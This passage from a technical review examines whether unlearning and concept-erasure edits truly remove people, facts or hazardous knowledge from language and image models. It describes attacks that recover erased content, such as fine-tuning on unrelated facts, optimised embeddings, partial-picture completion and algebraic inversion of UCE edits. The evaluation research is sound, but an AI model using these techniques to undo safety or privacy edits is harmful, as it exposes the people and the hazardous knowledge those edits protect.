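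Training to refuse almost stopped the model from answering questions, but it could still fill in most of the blanks. It had learned to respond to questions with "I do not know the answer", and a sentence with a blank doesn't look like a question. The instruction to forget had the lowest scores for the target in all three columns even though it removes nothing from the model, so a low score in this table is not evidence of removal.

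When Jin and colleagues retrained only four adjacent layers at a time, changing the early layers erased more about the person without affecting neighbouring knowledge, which fits the account of early enrichment. Erasing many people at once was much harder, and gradient ascent began to destroy the model at 30 people.

Researchers still use RWKU, usually on a smaller scale. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) erases the first ten people on RWKU's list, one at a time, from models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. It doesn't train the models on facts about these people beforehand, since RWKU is meant to test knowledge from the original training.

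### Invented authors and a model that never saw them

TOFU, another 2024 benchmark, uses invented people because nobody knows exactly how a model would answer questions about a real person, such as Stephen King, if it had never read about him. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to erase some of them. They also fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on only the retained authors, to see how a model behaves when it doesn't know the others.

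Shen and colleagues used TOFU to compare LUNAR with such a copy. Their deviation score combines word overlap with the correct answers for erased authors, F, and for retained authors, R:

DS = 100 · √( F² + (1 − R)² )

The ideal score is zero, which requires no overlap for erased authors and complete overlap for retained ones. The second column measures how closely the responses resemble a good refusal. All results are for Llama2-7B.

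| Model | Deviation score | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the erased authors | 31.7 | 0.429 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.7 | 0.456 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 0.509 |
| LUNAR | 14.9 | 0.608 |

LUNAR scored better than the model trained without the authors, on Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B as well. This is possible because a model that wasn't trained on a fact often outputs a guess, and guesses share words with the right answer. When Shen and colleagues asked for the date of an invented PISTOL contract, the model trained without it gave a wrong date, while the model treated with LUNAR answered that it couldn't determine the date. That answer is more useful, but less like the answer of a model trained without the contract. Refusing improves the deviation score, but by the stricter standard of resembling the comparison model, NPO came closer here.

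TOFU also has a weakness, because the model learns about the authors in a short round of fine-tuning after its main training. Facts learned this way may be easier to remove than facts about a celebrity who appears in thousands of training documents.

### Training on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose that a model knows the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an edit has removed this fact, the edited weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from those that would have resulted if the true answer had been 1949. In their notation,

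I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U the edit, Y the answer and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another and divide them into two groups, T and V. After erasing both groups, they fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. The measure is

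recovery rate = accuracy on V of the edited model after fine-tuning / accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning

The test fine-tunes the model on one set of facts, T, and then asks about another set, V, about which T contains no information. If the model can again answer the questions in V, the answers must have been in the weights all along, and fine-tuning on T only undid the suppression. Asking the original questions without fine-tuning can't show whether the model has lost the facts or learned not to output them, and fine-tuning on the facts being tested might teach them again.

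The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Deeb and Roger tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent with a term that preserves other knowledge. For knowledge from the model's original training, including hazardous biology and the years of historical events, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Most of the erased dates were still recoverable even after an RMU edit so strong that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%.

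The result was different for invented people. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random names and birth years, then tried to erase them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. After the same attack, a model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy, where random guessing among four options gives 25%. If the original model's accuracy was close to 100%, these two methods came close to removing the birth years from the model. This supports the concern that tests like TOFU make erasure look more durable than it would be for real people.

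Deeb and Roger also checked that the attack can recover facts that a model selectively suppresses. They trained the first half of the layers on birthdays and the second half to suppress some of them while producing others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35%, and fine-tuning on T raised it to 83%.

Recovering a fact proves that it was only hidden, but a fact that isn't recovered may still be in the model. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case fine-tuning on the facts in T would leave those in V hidden.

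Other studies support the main result without using facts about people. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) almost completely restored erased hazardous knowledge by training on unrelated data, which could not have retaught it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites work in which ten unrelated examples restored most of what RMU had suppressed. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend to be either reversible or too destructive.

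### Why the facts return, and edits designed to prevent it

Two studies from 2026 trace the problem to the directions that edits change. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and these main directions mostly carry content that the erased text shares with other text. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) found that in text about dangerous viruses, the main directions correspond to words such as "virus" and "the", while minor directions correspond to specific details. Ordinary methods mostly change the main directions, and fine-tuning on similar text soon changes them back.

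Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that fine-tuning reverses:

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T)

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along direction k, T the number of fine-tuning steps and c a constant. If c·σ_k²·T is 3 for a main direction, fine-tuning reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

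Their method, MCU, therefore removes the main directions from the activations before calculating the erasure loss. It works best together with CIR, an earlier method that filters the same kind of directions out of the weight updates. Xiao and colleagues repeated Deeb and Roger's test, which asks for the years of historical events, on Llama 3.1 8B. The original model answered 68.4% of these questions correctly and scored 65.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

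| Method | Accuracy after erasure | After fine-tuning on other facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

MLP Breaking trains the model to make its MLP outputs perpendicular to the original ones. With both additions, it left accuracy not far above chance and did little damage to general knowledge. CIR accounts for most of the improvement over plain RMU, and MCU adds a little more.

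These are the strongest results so far on this test, but they may not mean that the dates are gone. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor directions as storing information specific to individual examples, so an edit there might hide each date separately. Deeb and Roger's attack could miss dates hidden this way.

Sondej and colleagues tested their method, RepSelect, on real people. It weakens the main directions in the weight update. They erased RWKU's first ten people together from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, then fine-tuned the models on half of the erased passages. RepSelect lowered the probability of the original answers after fine-tuning 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five rival methods, across these people and four other sets of erased material. The ratios are large partly because the rivals lowered the probability very little. Every method had to stop once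 it noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary text, and some had barely begun to erase the target by then.

The result for people is also hard to interpret. In a follow-up test, Qwen3.5 9B assigned the answers a probability of 23.8% after it was edited with the version of RepSelect that Sondej and colleagues now recommend and then fine-tuned. Without a comparison model that has never read about these ten people, it is unclear how much of that probability reflects surviving knowledge and how much reflects guessing. The fine-tuning passages describe the same people as the test, so they may also have retaught the model some of the answers.

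### Distilling an edited model into a fresh one

The most convincing evidence of removal comes from discarding the old weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to test whether perfect behaviour is enough to establish that knowledge has been removed. They trained a small model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and an otherwise identical model on English only. Korean was the knowledge to be erased, and the English-only model was the reference for a model without it.

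Lee and colleagues then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as their teacher. But when fine-tuned on Korean, the student with the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the other, which learned at about the same speed as the English-only model. Two models can therefore behave almost identically even when one still contains suppressed knowledge that the other never had.

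A provider doesn't have a perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues also used models edited with RMU and two other methods as teachers. Fresh students relearned the erased material much more slowly than the edited models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without it, which by this measure is close to removal.

The main drawback is cost, which Sondej and colleagues put on the order of the original training. Lee and colleagues reduce it by damaging the edited model instead of starting from scratch:

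θ_student = (1 − α) θ_edited + α β N

where N is random noise, β its scale and α the degree of damage. Distillation then repairs the student. A higher α makes relearning slower but requires more repair. At its strongest setting, this method, UNDO, resisted relearning as well as a model trained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

The gains were smaller in a more realistic test, in which Lee and colleagues erased hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25. Relearning became slower, but general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student model needed more training, because they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as the original model had seen.

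Lee and colleagues didn't try to remove knowledge of people, which may be harder to remove than knowledge of a language. Facts about a celebrity appear in texts on many subjects, and the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions on those texts. A teacher that refuses direct questions about the person but still completes sentences about them, like the refusal-trained model in RWKU, would probably pass those facts on to the student. Distillation can produce a student without these facts only if the edit to the teacher also suppresses them in ordinary text.

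## Damage to other people and to the rest of the picture

An edit can stop an image model from drawing a person by name and still fail in three ways. The model may lose the ability to draw someone else whose name, face or profession resembles the target's. It may still draw the target when a prompt describes them without naming them. The edit may also change the rest of the scene. Papers that introduce a method usually test for only some of these failures, so broader benchmarks are a useful check on their results.

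### Why other people change

Image models don't store people separately. "Bill Clinton" and "Bill Murray" share a first name, politicians appear in similar captions and settings, and all faces depend on the same general features. An edit meant to block one person also affects everyone else who shares what it changes.

In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) looked for the neighbours of three celebrities. They compared each name's text embedding with those of Wikipedia titles, dropped abstract and obscure entries, and ranked the rest by similarity in CLIP. Elon Musk's neighbours include Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Tim Cook, who also run technology companies. Bill Clinton's include Hillary Clinton and other politicians. Anna Kendrick's include the actresses Emma Kenney, Emily Kinney and Kyla Kenedy,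 so similar spelling may also make names neighbours.

The damage extends beyond people. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) erased ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time. For each celebrity, they took the 100 dictionary entries closest to the name in CLIP and generated ten pictures of each entry. The unedited model drew the right subject in 48% of pictures. This fell to 43% after concept ablation, 37% after UCE, 24% after MACE and 20% after ESD. After MACE erased Taylor Swift, the number of correct pictures out of ten fell from ten to one for "prince" and from ten to two for "rapper". MACE did much better in its own celebrity test, but the retained people in that test were on its protected list.

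The shared features can be as specific as a colour. When ESD erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the share of successful pictures of bananas fell from 80% to 20%. With MACE it fell to 40%, and the example banana was the wrong colour. For a person, the shared features might be hair colour or age.

As in the tests of SPEED, the damage grows with the number of targets. In *GRACE*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) raised the number of celebrities erased from Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 10 to 50. Recognition of retained celebrities fell from 86.4% to 78.6% with MACE, and from 88.7% to 83.0% with their own method, GRACE. GRACE trains small modules that act mainly when the picture's features point towards a target.

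### How far retained people drift

Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee and Marilyn Monroe from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how much the pictures of each person they meant to keep changed. The table gives the Fréchet distance between pictures from the edited and unedited models. SPM trains a small adapter for each target, while AdaVD and CARE subtract a direction from the value vectors.

| Erased | Retained | MACE | SPM | AdaVD | CARE |
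|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | Marilyn Monroe | 74.8 | 26.9 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Bruce Lee | Melania Trump | 68.8 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Bruce Lee | Anne Hathaway | 75.1 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Bruce Lee | Tom Cruise | 71.2 | 28.5 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Marilyn Monroe | Bruce Lee | 76.2 | 32.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Marilyn Monroe | Melania Trump | 71.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Marilyn Monroe | Anne Hathaway | 74.9 | 22.9 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
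| Marilyn Monroe | Tom Cruise | 73.1 | 19.3 | 9.3 | 4.5 |

MACE changed everyone by nearly the same amount, whichever person it erased. This looks more like a general change in the model's pictures than damage to people who resemble the target. With the other methods, the amount of change depended more on the person, but not in an obvious way. For example, when AdaVD erased Monroe, it changed the two men more than the two women. Visible resemblance is therefore a poor guide to who will be affected, and a test with only a few hand-picked lookalikes could miss the worst cases.

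### Two people in one picture

A prompt that names two people tests precision more directly because the edit has to erase one face and spare the other. Lee, Lim and Chun introduced a benchmark of such prompts in 2025 with their method GLoCE, which adds a small low-rank module to the image features. A gate activates the module only where it detects the target, so the rest of the picture should stay the same.

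Each prompt describes a target with a randomly chosen second celebrity, for example in a portrait or at an event. The benchmark keeps only prompts for which GIPHY's detector recognises both people in the unedited model's picture with at least 99% confidence. Shi and colleagues used the benchmark to compare ten methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 150 pictures per target. In each cell below, the first number is how often the detector still recognised the erased person, and the second is how often it recognised the retained person.

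| Method | Anna Kendrick erased | Elon Musk erased | Bill Clinton erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.7% / 22.7% | 0.7% / 39.3% | 0.0% / 14.7% |
| ESD-x | 0.7% / 61.3% | 26.7% / 57.3% | 4.0% / 46.0% |
| RECE | 0.0% / 46.7% | 0.7% / 24.7% | 0.0% / 20.0% |
| UCE | 0.0% / 58.0% | 2.0% / 56.7% | 0.0% / 58.7% |
| SPM | 0.0% / 43.3% | 58.0% / 72.7% | 5.3% / 58.0% |
| MACE | 10.0% / 78.0% | 0.0% / 70.7% | 8.0% / 65.3% |
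| AdaVD | 0.0% / 72.7% | 0.0% / 84.0% | 0.0% / 82.0% |
| SLD | 0.0% / 93.3% | 3.3% / 92.0% | 2.7% / 94.7% |
| GLoCE | 1.3% / 94.7% | 0.7% / 95.3% | 0.0% / 95.3% |
| NLCE | 0.0% / 94.0% | 0.0% / 93.3% | 1.3% / 96.7% |

ESD-u erased Clinton completely, but the other person was recognisable in only one picture in seven. The text encoder may explain part of this damage. If the target's name comes first in the prompt, the embedding of the second name also contains traces of the target's name. An edit that acts on these traces can weaken the second person's likeness too.

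The two numbers in a cell don't show how often a single picture met both goals. For MACE and Clinton, the share of pictures without Clinton but with the other person could be anywhere from 57% to 65%. The test is also stricter about retained people, who count only if the detector is at least 90% confident, so it may exaggerate the damage to them.

NLCE, short for neighbor-aware localized concept erasure, is the method of Shi and colleagues. It first changes the key and value matrices with the operator

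P = I − β P_target + γ P_neighbours P_target

where P_target and P_neighbours keep only the parts of a vector that lie along the directions of the target and its neighbours, and β and γ set their strengths. The operator removes the target's part of the vector, then restores whatever the neighbours share with it. NLCE next uses attention maps to find where traces of the target remain, reduces attention to them there, and sets the image features in those areas to zero.

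Suppose the target is at (1, 0), a neighbour is at (0.6, 0.8), and β and γ are both 1. Removing only the target's direction leaves the neighbour at (0, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to its original position. Restoring the shared part moves the neighbour to about (0.22, 1.09) and raises the similarity to 0.90. But it also moves the target to (0.36, 0.48), which is in exactly the same direction as the neighbour's original position.

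The same thing seems to happen in pictures. After Shi and colleagues erased a type of flower, a classifier identified the new pictures as similar flowers. If the target were Musk, the model might draw someone who looks like Bezos. Tok warned about this problem with using real people as replacements.

The celebrity test doesn't show whether NLCE protects neighbours, because the second person was chosen at random. The evidence on neighbours comes from tests with flowers and dog breeds. When the target was the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a classifier still recognised it in 84% of GLoCE's pictures and 16% of NLCE's. It recognised other breeds 74% of the time with GLoCE and 79% with NLCE.

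### Subtypes, descriptions and other languages

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasing a general concept also erases its subtypes. Their benchmark covers 79 everyday objects, each in 64 versions that vary in size, colour and material. They applied six methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. After "vehicle" was erased, CLIP still found a vehicle in 92% to 95% of pictures when the prompts named specific types such as cars, compared with 96% before. Erased objects also returned more often when the prompt added details to their names. In one example, all the methods erased "bird", but the models still drew a red bird. Across all versions of the erased objects, CLIP found the object in 23% to 34% of pictures.

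The benchmark leaves out people, whose names seem easier to suppress in varied prompts. Moon and colleagues had a language model write 10,000 prompts per celebrity that put the person in different clothes, places and activities. GIPHY's detector recognised the target in 62.8% of pictures from the unedited model, 8.5% after ESD, 2.2% after concept ablation and 0.1% after UCE. One reason may be that a picture must show a specific face to count as Brad Pitt, whereas a bird of any colour still counts as a bird.

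The failure rates behind these averages vary widely between people. ESD failed in 21.2% of pictures for Leonardo DiCaprio but only 3.7% for Lady Gaga. When Moon and colleagues translated prompts into five other European languages, the failure rate for concept ablation rose from 2.2% to 12.8%, while UCE's stayed at 0.1%. A celebrity's name is usually the same in all these languages, so the surrounding words probably caused the increase.

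Wei and colleagues found that erased objects can reappear when a prompt describes them without naming them. After MACE had erased an object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier detected it in 1.4% of pictures when the prompt named it, and in 29.5% when the prompt described it at length. The researchers didn't test synonyms for celebrities.

Their test with descriptions of celebrities would make even a useless edit seem successful, because the unedited model produced the right person from only 4.0% of short descriptions and 7.5% of long ones. After concept ablation, the person appeared more often, in 9.3% and 10.8% of pictures. A fair test needs descriptions that reliably lead the unedited model to draw the person, as "James Bond" did with Daniel Craig.

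### Changes to the scene

Erasing one object can change how the model draws the others. Saha and colleagues used prompts such as "a wooden bench and a bird". After they erased "bench", the model drew a wooden bird, and the attention map for "wooden" had moved from the bench to the bird. In the unedited model, CLIP detected the target object's attribute on the other object in 35% of pictures. After the edits, the rate ranged from 52% for UCE to 61% for SPM. In a picture of two people, an erased person's beard or clothes might move to the other person, but this benchmark can't show whether they do.

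To check the rest of the scene, Moon and colleagues used a language model to list the physical things in a prompt apart from the celebrity, and a vision-language model to check whether each one appeared. In the unedited model's pictures, 55.5% of them appeared, compared with 58.7% after concept ablation, 54.4% after MACE and 47.0% after Receler. The increase after concept ablation may be because a celebrity often takes up much of the picture, leaving less room for other things. However, the check only covers whether something is present, so it misses changes in position or layout.

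Shi and colleagues used a measure that does detect such changes. They found the target's face in the original picture, traced its outline with a segmentation program, and compared everything outside that outline before and after the edit. By this measure, NLCE changed the surroundings less than SLD did for all three celebrities, and less than GLoCE did for two of them.

Gong and colleagues found that editing earlier in the denoising process erased targets more strongly but did more damage to neighbouring concepts and overall quality. This fits the account of the two Pauls, whose pictures look alike at first and differ later.

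### What the measures can miss

A CLIP score measures how well the whole picture matches a text, so it can fall because the face has changed, the background has changed or the picture is spoiled. Upman and colleagues don't report what a good picture of a different man would score on the prompts for Bruce Lee, so we can't tell from CARE's low score alone whether the edit replaced Lee or ruined the picture.

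CLIP scores and Fréchet distances can also give conflicting results for retained concepts. When CARE erased Snoopy, pictures of SpongeBob had a smaller Fréchet distance than with AdaVD, which suggests that CARE preserved SpongeBob better. But SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7 with CARE and hardly changed with AdaVD. The 22.7 could be an error in the table, since the score was 27.2 when CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey.

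General measures of image quality can hide damage too. Wei and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance between generated pictures and ordinary photographs, where a lower distance should mean better quality. In the celebrity tests, the distance fell from 130 for the unedited model to 84 after ESD. Portraits differ from most everyday photographs, so a model that stops producing them can get a better score. In Moon and colleagues' tests, MACE slightly lowered the distance for ordinary captions, from 13.2 to 13.0, but halved the success rate for words related to the target.

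GIPHY's detector tests facial identity more directly, but it can recognise only the celebrities on its list. If an edit turns the target into a close lookalike who isn't on the list, the detector may return another name, and the edit would then be counted as a success. Different settings may also have affected Wei and colleagues' results for retained celebrities, both after concept ablation and after other edits. Random celebrities also became easier to recognise after MACE and UCE. Generating a picture took 16.0 seconds after UCE instead of 2.5, although UCE changes only the weights and shouldn't slow the model down.

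An edit can seem more successful than it is if pictures without a visible face count as successes. Suppose an edit leaves a visible face in only 60 of 100 pictures, and 15 of those faces still look like Brad Pitt. The failure rate is 15% over all pictures but 25% among those with a face. The two-person test partly guards against this error, because a ruined picture also lowers the score for the retained person. But its samples are small, so even if the detector finds the target in none of 150 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence.

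To justify the claim that Brad Pitt no longer appears, researchers would need to test the edited model with his name in many scenes and languages, and with descriptions and film roles that lead the unedited model to draw him. For each group of prompts, they should report how many pictures contain a usable face and compare those faces with real photographs of Pitt. They should set the cut-off for a match beforehand, using pairs of different people, and have human judges look for partial likenesses.

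The claim that the edit affects only Pitt needs further testing on pictures of him with someone else, and on people who share his name, profession or appearance but weren't explicitly protected by the edit. Comparing the results with pictures the unedited model makes from the same starting noise would show how the edit changed the rest of the scene. Moon and colleagues' benchmark has the widest range of prompts, and the two-person test has the best control for spoiled pictures. But both rely on GIPHY's detector to identify people, so both could miss a partial likeness.

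## Removed or hidden: tests on edited models with fixed weights

If an edited model draws Brad Pitt again after further training, it may have learned his face from that training. Tests that leave the weights unchanged avoid this problem. They give the edited model unusual inputs and check whether it produces the target. But the inputs can also carry information about the target, so the best tests include a comparison with a model that never learned the target, though few studies do this.

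### Two accounts of what an edit does

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing a target. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw the target, but the prompt no longer steers it there. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the model towards the target, but the model has become unlikely to draw it whatever the prompt.

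Bayes' rule separates the two. For a picture x and a prompt c,

log P(x | c) = log P(x) + log P(c | x) − log P(c)

P(x), the unconditional likelihood, is how likely the model is to draw x with an empty prompt. P(c | x) is the probability that the prompt fits the picture, and the last term is the same for every picture. Avoidance changes P(c | x), while destruction lowers P(x). In classifier-free guidance, the prediction for the empty prompt corresponds to P(x), and the difference multiplied by the guidance scale corresponds to P(c | x).

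The two accounts predict different results. If an edit only diverts guidance, the target should return whenever an input other than the usual prompt, such as an unusual embedding or part of a picture, leads the model to it. The replacement pictures should vary, because the prompt no longer points to anything in particular. If the edit has made the target itself unlikely, these inputs should mostly fail, and the model should produce the closest thing it still can. The edit should also damage related concepts more, because they share features with the target.

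Some methods can only produce avoidance. SPEED changes only the cross-attention matrices and requires their outputs for the empty prompt to stay the same. If this holds exactly, P(x) doesn't change for any picture, including those of the erased person. Push–pull training is also designed to preserve the empty-prompt prediction. Preserving it protects ordinary pictures but conflicts with making the person unlikely.

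Destruction in this sense is a weaker condition than full removal, because it doesn't cover how quickly the model would relearn the target.

### Seven edits under several tests

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The targets were ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes, and three artistic styles, but no people. Five methods were UCE, RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u and gradient ascent on pictures of the target. The sixth, the task-vector method, trains a copy of the model to draw the target better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. The seventh, STEREO, searches for inputs that bring the target back and trains the model against them.

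One test optimised a text embedding to reproduce example pictures of the target. This raised the rate at which a classifier recognised the target from 4.4% to 71.2% for UCE, but only from 0% to 6.3% for STEREO. STEREO's resistance came with more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.8% of its pictures, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

The table gives recognition of the target for six of the methods in five tests, and recognition of unrelated concepts in the last column.

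| Method | Optimised embedding | Optimised words | Hidden area filled in | Partial picture finished | Classifier guidance and noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 69.1% | 42.7% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% | 69.1% | 37.8% | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 68.2% | 36.5% | 36.7% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 10.3% | 66.8% | 2.4% | 35.1% | 60.4% |
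| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 63.8% | 3.2% | 20.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 61.7% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 52.2% |

In the third test, the edited model filled in the hidden middle of a picture of the target. All six methods scored above 60%, but the visible border probably accounts for much of this. Even gradient ascent passed 60%, though it scored below 7% in every other test, and a classifier may recognise a garbage truck from its wheels and the street around it. The test would be more informative if the target were a person, because hair and clothes reveal little about a hidden face, so a correct face would have to come mostly from the model.

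In the fourth test, the original model ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finished the picture. RECE had resisted the search over words slightly better than the task-vector method, with 7.2% against 10.3%, but it restored the target from 36.5% of partial pictures, compared with 2.4% for the task-vector method. RECE changes only the cross-attention matrices and leaves unchanged the layers that develop a partial picture from its own content. For a person, five steps would probably produce only a vague outline, and any likeness would depend more on what the edited model added.

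A simpler test kept the usual prompt and made the sampling more random. Recognition of the erased object reached 30.7% for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE, but only 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. Even a standard sampler that adds some noise at each step brought the erased object back in 13% to 20% of pictures from the first three methods, while a sampler without added noise almost never did. A user could recover an erased object by accident, and testing only one sampler may overstate the erasure.

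The fifth test combined added noise with a small classifier that detects the target in a noisy latent and steers the picture towards it. The classifier itself contains information about the target, which could inflate the results. But with the same kind of guidance, gradient ascent stayed at 4.1%, while STEREO, which damages unrelated concepts about as much, reached 20.3%. The classifier alone therefore probably doesn't explain STEREO's result. STEREO looks much more thorough under input optimisation, where it scored 6.3%.

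Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also looked at what the edited models generated in place of the target. As edits became stronger, models edited with gradient ascent or the task-vector method tended to settle on one replacement, while ESD's images varied more. This fits the two accounts but is weak evidence on its own, because UCE is designed to map every target to a chosen replacement and so can produce consistent images by changing guidance alone.

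Lu, Kriplani and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance and that no single test is enough. Gradient ascent comes closest to destroying the target concept. It also does considerable general damage, but that can't explain why the target almost disappeared while the model still drew about half of the unrelated concepts correctly. The other methods are harder to classify. For example, the task-vector method resists input optimisation about as well as STEREO, but classifier guidance recovers the target from it more easily.

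### Erased people and a control

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven erasure methods without changing the edited models' weights. On average across the methods, optimising the input raised the rate at which GIPHY's detector recognised two erased actors from about 8% to 67%.

Such a search uses pictures of the target, so it might supply a likeness that the model didn't already have. Pham and colleagues checked this with four film characters. Recovery worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, who were rare or absent in the training data, than for Sonic and Miles Morales, who appeared often. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without any zeros, and the search reproduced zeros less well in that model.

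This control makes it more likely that the edited models had kept the actors' faces. But the evidence is a set of example pictures, and it includes no test on a human face unfamiliar to the model. A model that has learned thousands of faces may approximate a new one much better than a model that has learned nine digits can approximate a tenth. A closer control would run the same search for people whose pictures the model has never seen and measure the likeness with a face recogniser.

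Pham and colleagues suspect that these edits work like input filters, blocking the usual embedding of a target while other embeddings can still produce the target. For UCE, the algebra supports this explanation.

### How an edited matrix can still give the old output

In the worked example for UCE with one retained person, an unusual input still produced the target's old output, because the edited matrix has an inverse. Its rows are (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), so its determinant is

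0 × 0.25 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.75

A square matrix has an inverse if its determinant isn't zero. Here the inverse has rows (−1/3, 1) and (4/3, 0). Multiplying it by the old output, (1, 0), gives (−1/3, 4/3), the input that produces that output.

A real model is more complicated. The key and value matrices in the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 turn one embedding of 768 numbers into 24,960 numbers in total. A substitute embedding would have to restore all of them. In general, 768 numbers can't satisfy 24,960 separate conditions, but UCE is a special case. The output it aims for is W_old c*, where c* is the embedding of the replacement, so W_old appears in every term of the first bracket of its formula. Taking it out gives

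W = W_old M

M = ( Σ_i c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ ) ( Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ )⁻¹

M depends only on the embeddings, so it is the same for every layer if every layer uses the same lists. UCE's edit to all 32 matrices is therefore equivalent to leaving them unchanged and multiplying each text embedding by M first. If M has an inverse, the single embedding M⁻¹c restores the target's old key and value in every layer.

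For one target, the determinant of M is

det M = 1 − cᵀN⁻¹c + cᵀN⁻¹c*

where N is the second bracket. In the worked example this is 1 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.75, as before. With real embeddings, it would be exactly zero only by coincidence. The argument fits the results of Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, in which UCE had the highest recovery rate under input optimisation.

The same factor doesn't appear in MACE, which trains a separate change for each layer, or in ESD-x. After such edits, there may be no embedding that restores every old key and value exactly. But an approximation can be enough, since input optimisation still recovered 65.9% of targets after ESD-x.

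The algebra also doesn't show that any written prompt can produce the substitute embedding. In the example, (−1/3, 4/3) has a length of 1.37, while the people's embeddings all have length 1. If the text encoder could produce only vectors of length 1, the nearest equivalent would be (−0.24, 0.97), and its output, (0.73, 0), would point in the old direction but be weaker. Real encoders also limit which embeddings are possible, so a user who can only type words can't choose an arbitrary one. This may be why the search over words recovered 26.8% of UCE's targets, compared with 71.2% for the search over embeddings.

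The inverse matters for UCE because the restored keys and values enter a network whose other layers still work as they did before the edit. An inverse alone isn't evidence of memory, because a square matrix of random numbers almost always has one, and a model with random key and value matrices couldn't follow prompts.

### Reflecting a direction or deleting it

Activation steering provides a second example. Merged steering with β = 2 and no clipping multiplies each activation by I − 2ssᵀ, which is its own inverse:

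(I − 2ssᵀ)(I − 2ssᵀ) = I − 4ssᵀ + 4s(sᵀs)sᵀ = I

because s has length one and therefore sᵀs = 1. The edit loses no information, and anyone who knows s can reverse it exactly.

The matrix I − βssᵀ has determinant 1 − β, so the edit deletes the direction s only when β = 1. In the CASteer example, that strength turns both (2, 1) and (0.8, −0.6) into (0.8, −0.6), so the original activation can't be recovered from the output. A provider who doubles β to 2 may suppress the person more effectively, but the edit then becomes reversible.

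Even with β = 1, the edit deletes only one direction from that layer's output, which has at least 320 dimensions per patch in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A skip connection also carries the patch's existing features around cross-attention and adds the layer's output to them, so information about a face can reach later layers without passing through the edited matrix. Merging such an edit into all 16 cross-attention layers would delete one direction from each layer's output, and images of other people would lose those directions too.

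Clipping makes steering impossible to invert, because two different activations can give the same output. With β = 2, clipped steering turns (2, 1) into (−0.4, −2.2) and leaves an activation that was already (−0.4, −2.2) unchanged. But a provider can't merge clipped steering into the weights.

### Starting noise that leads to an erased picture

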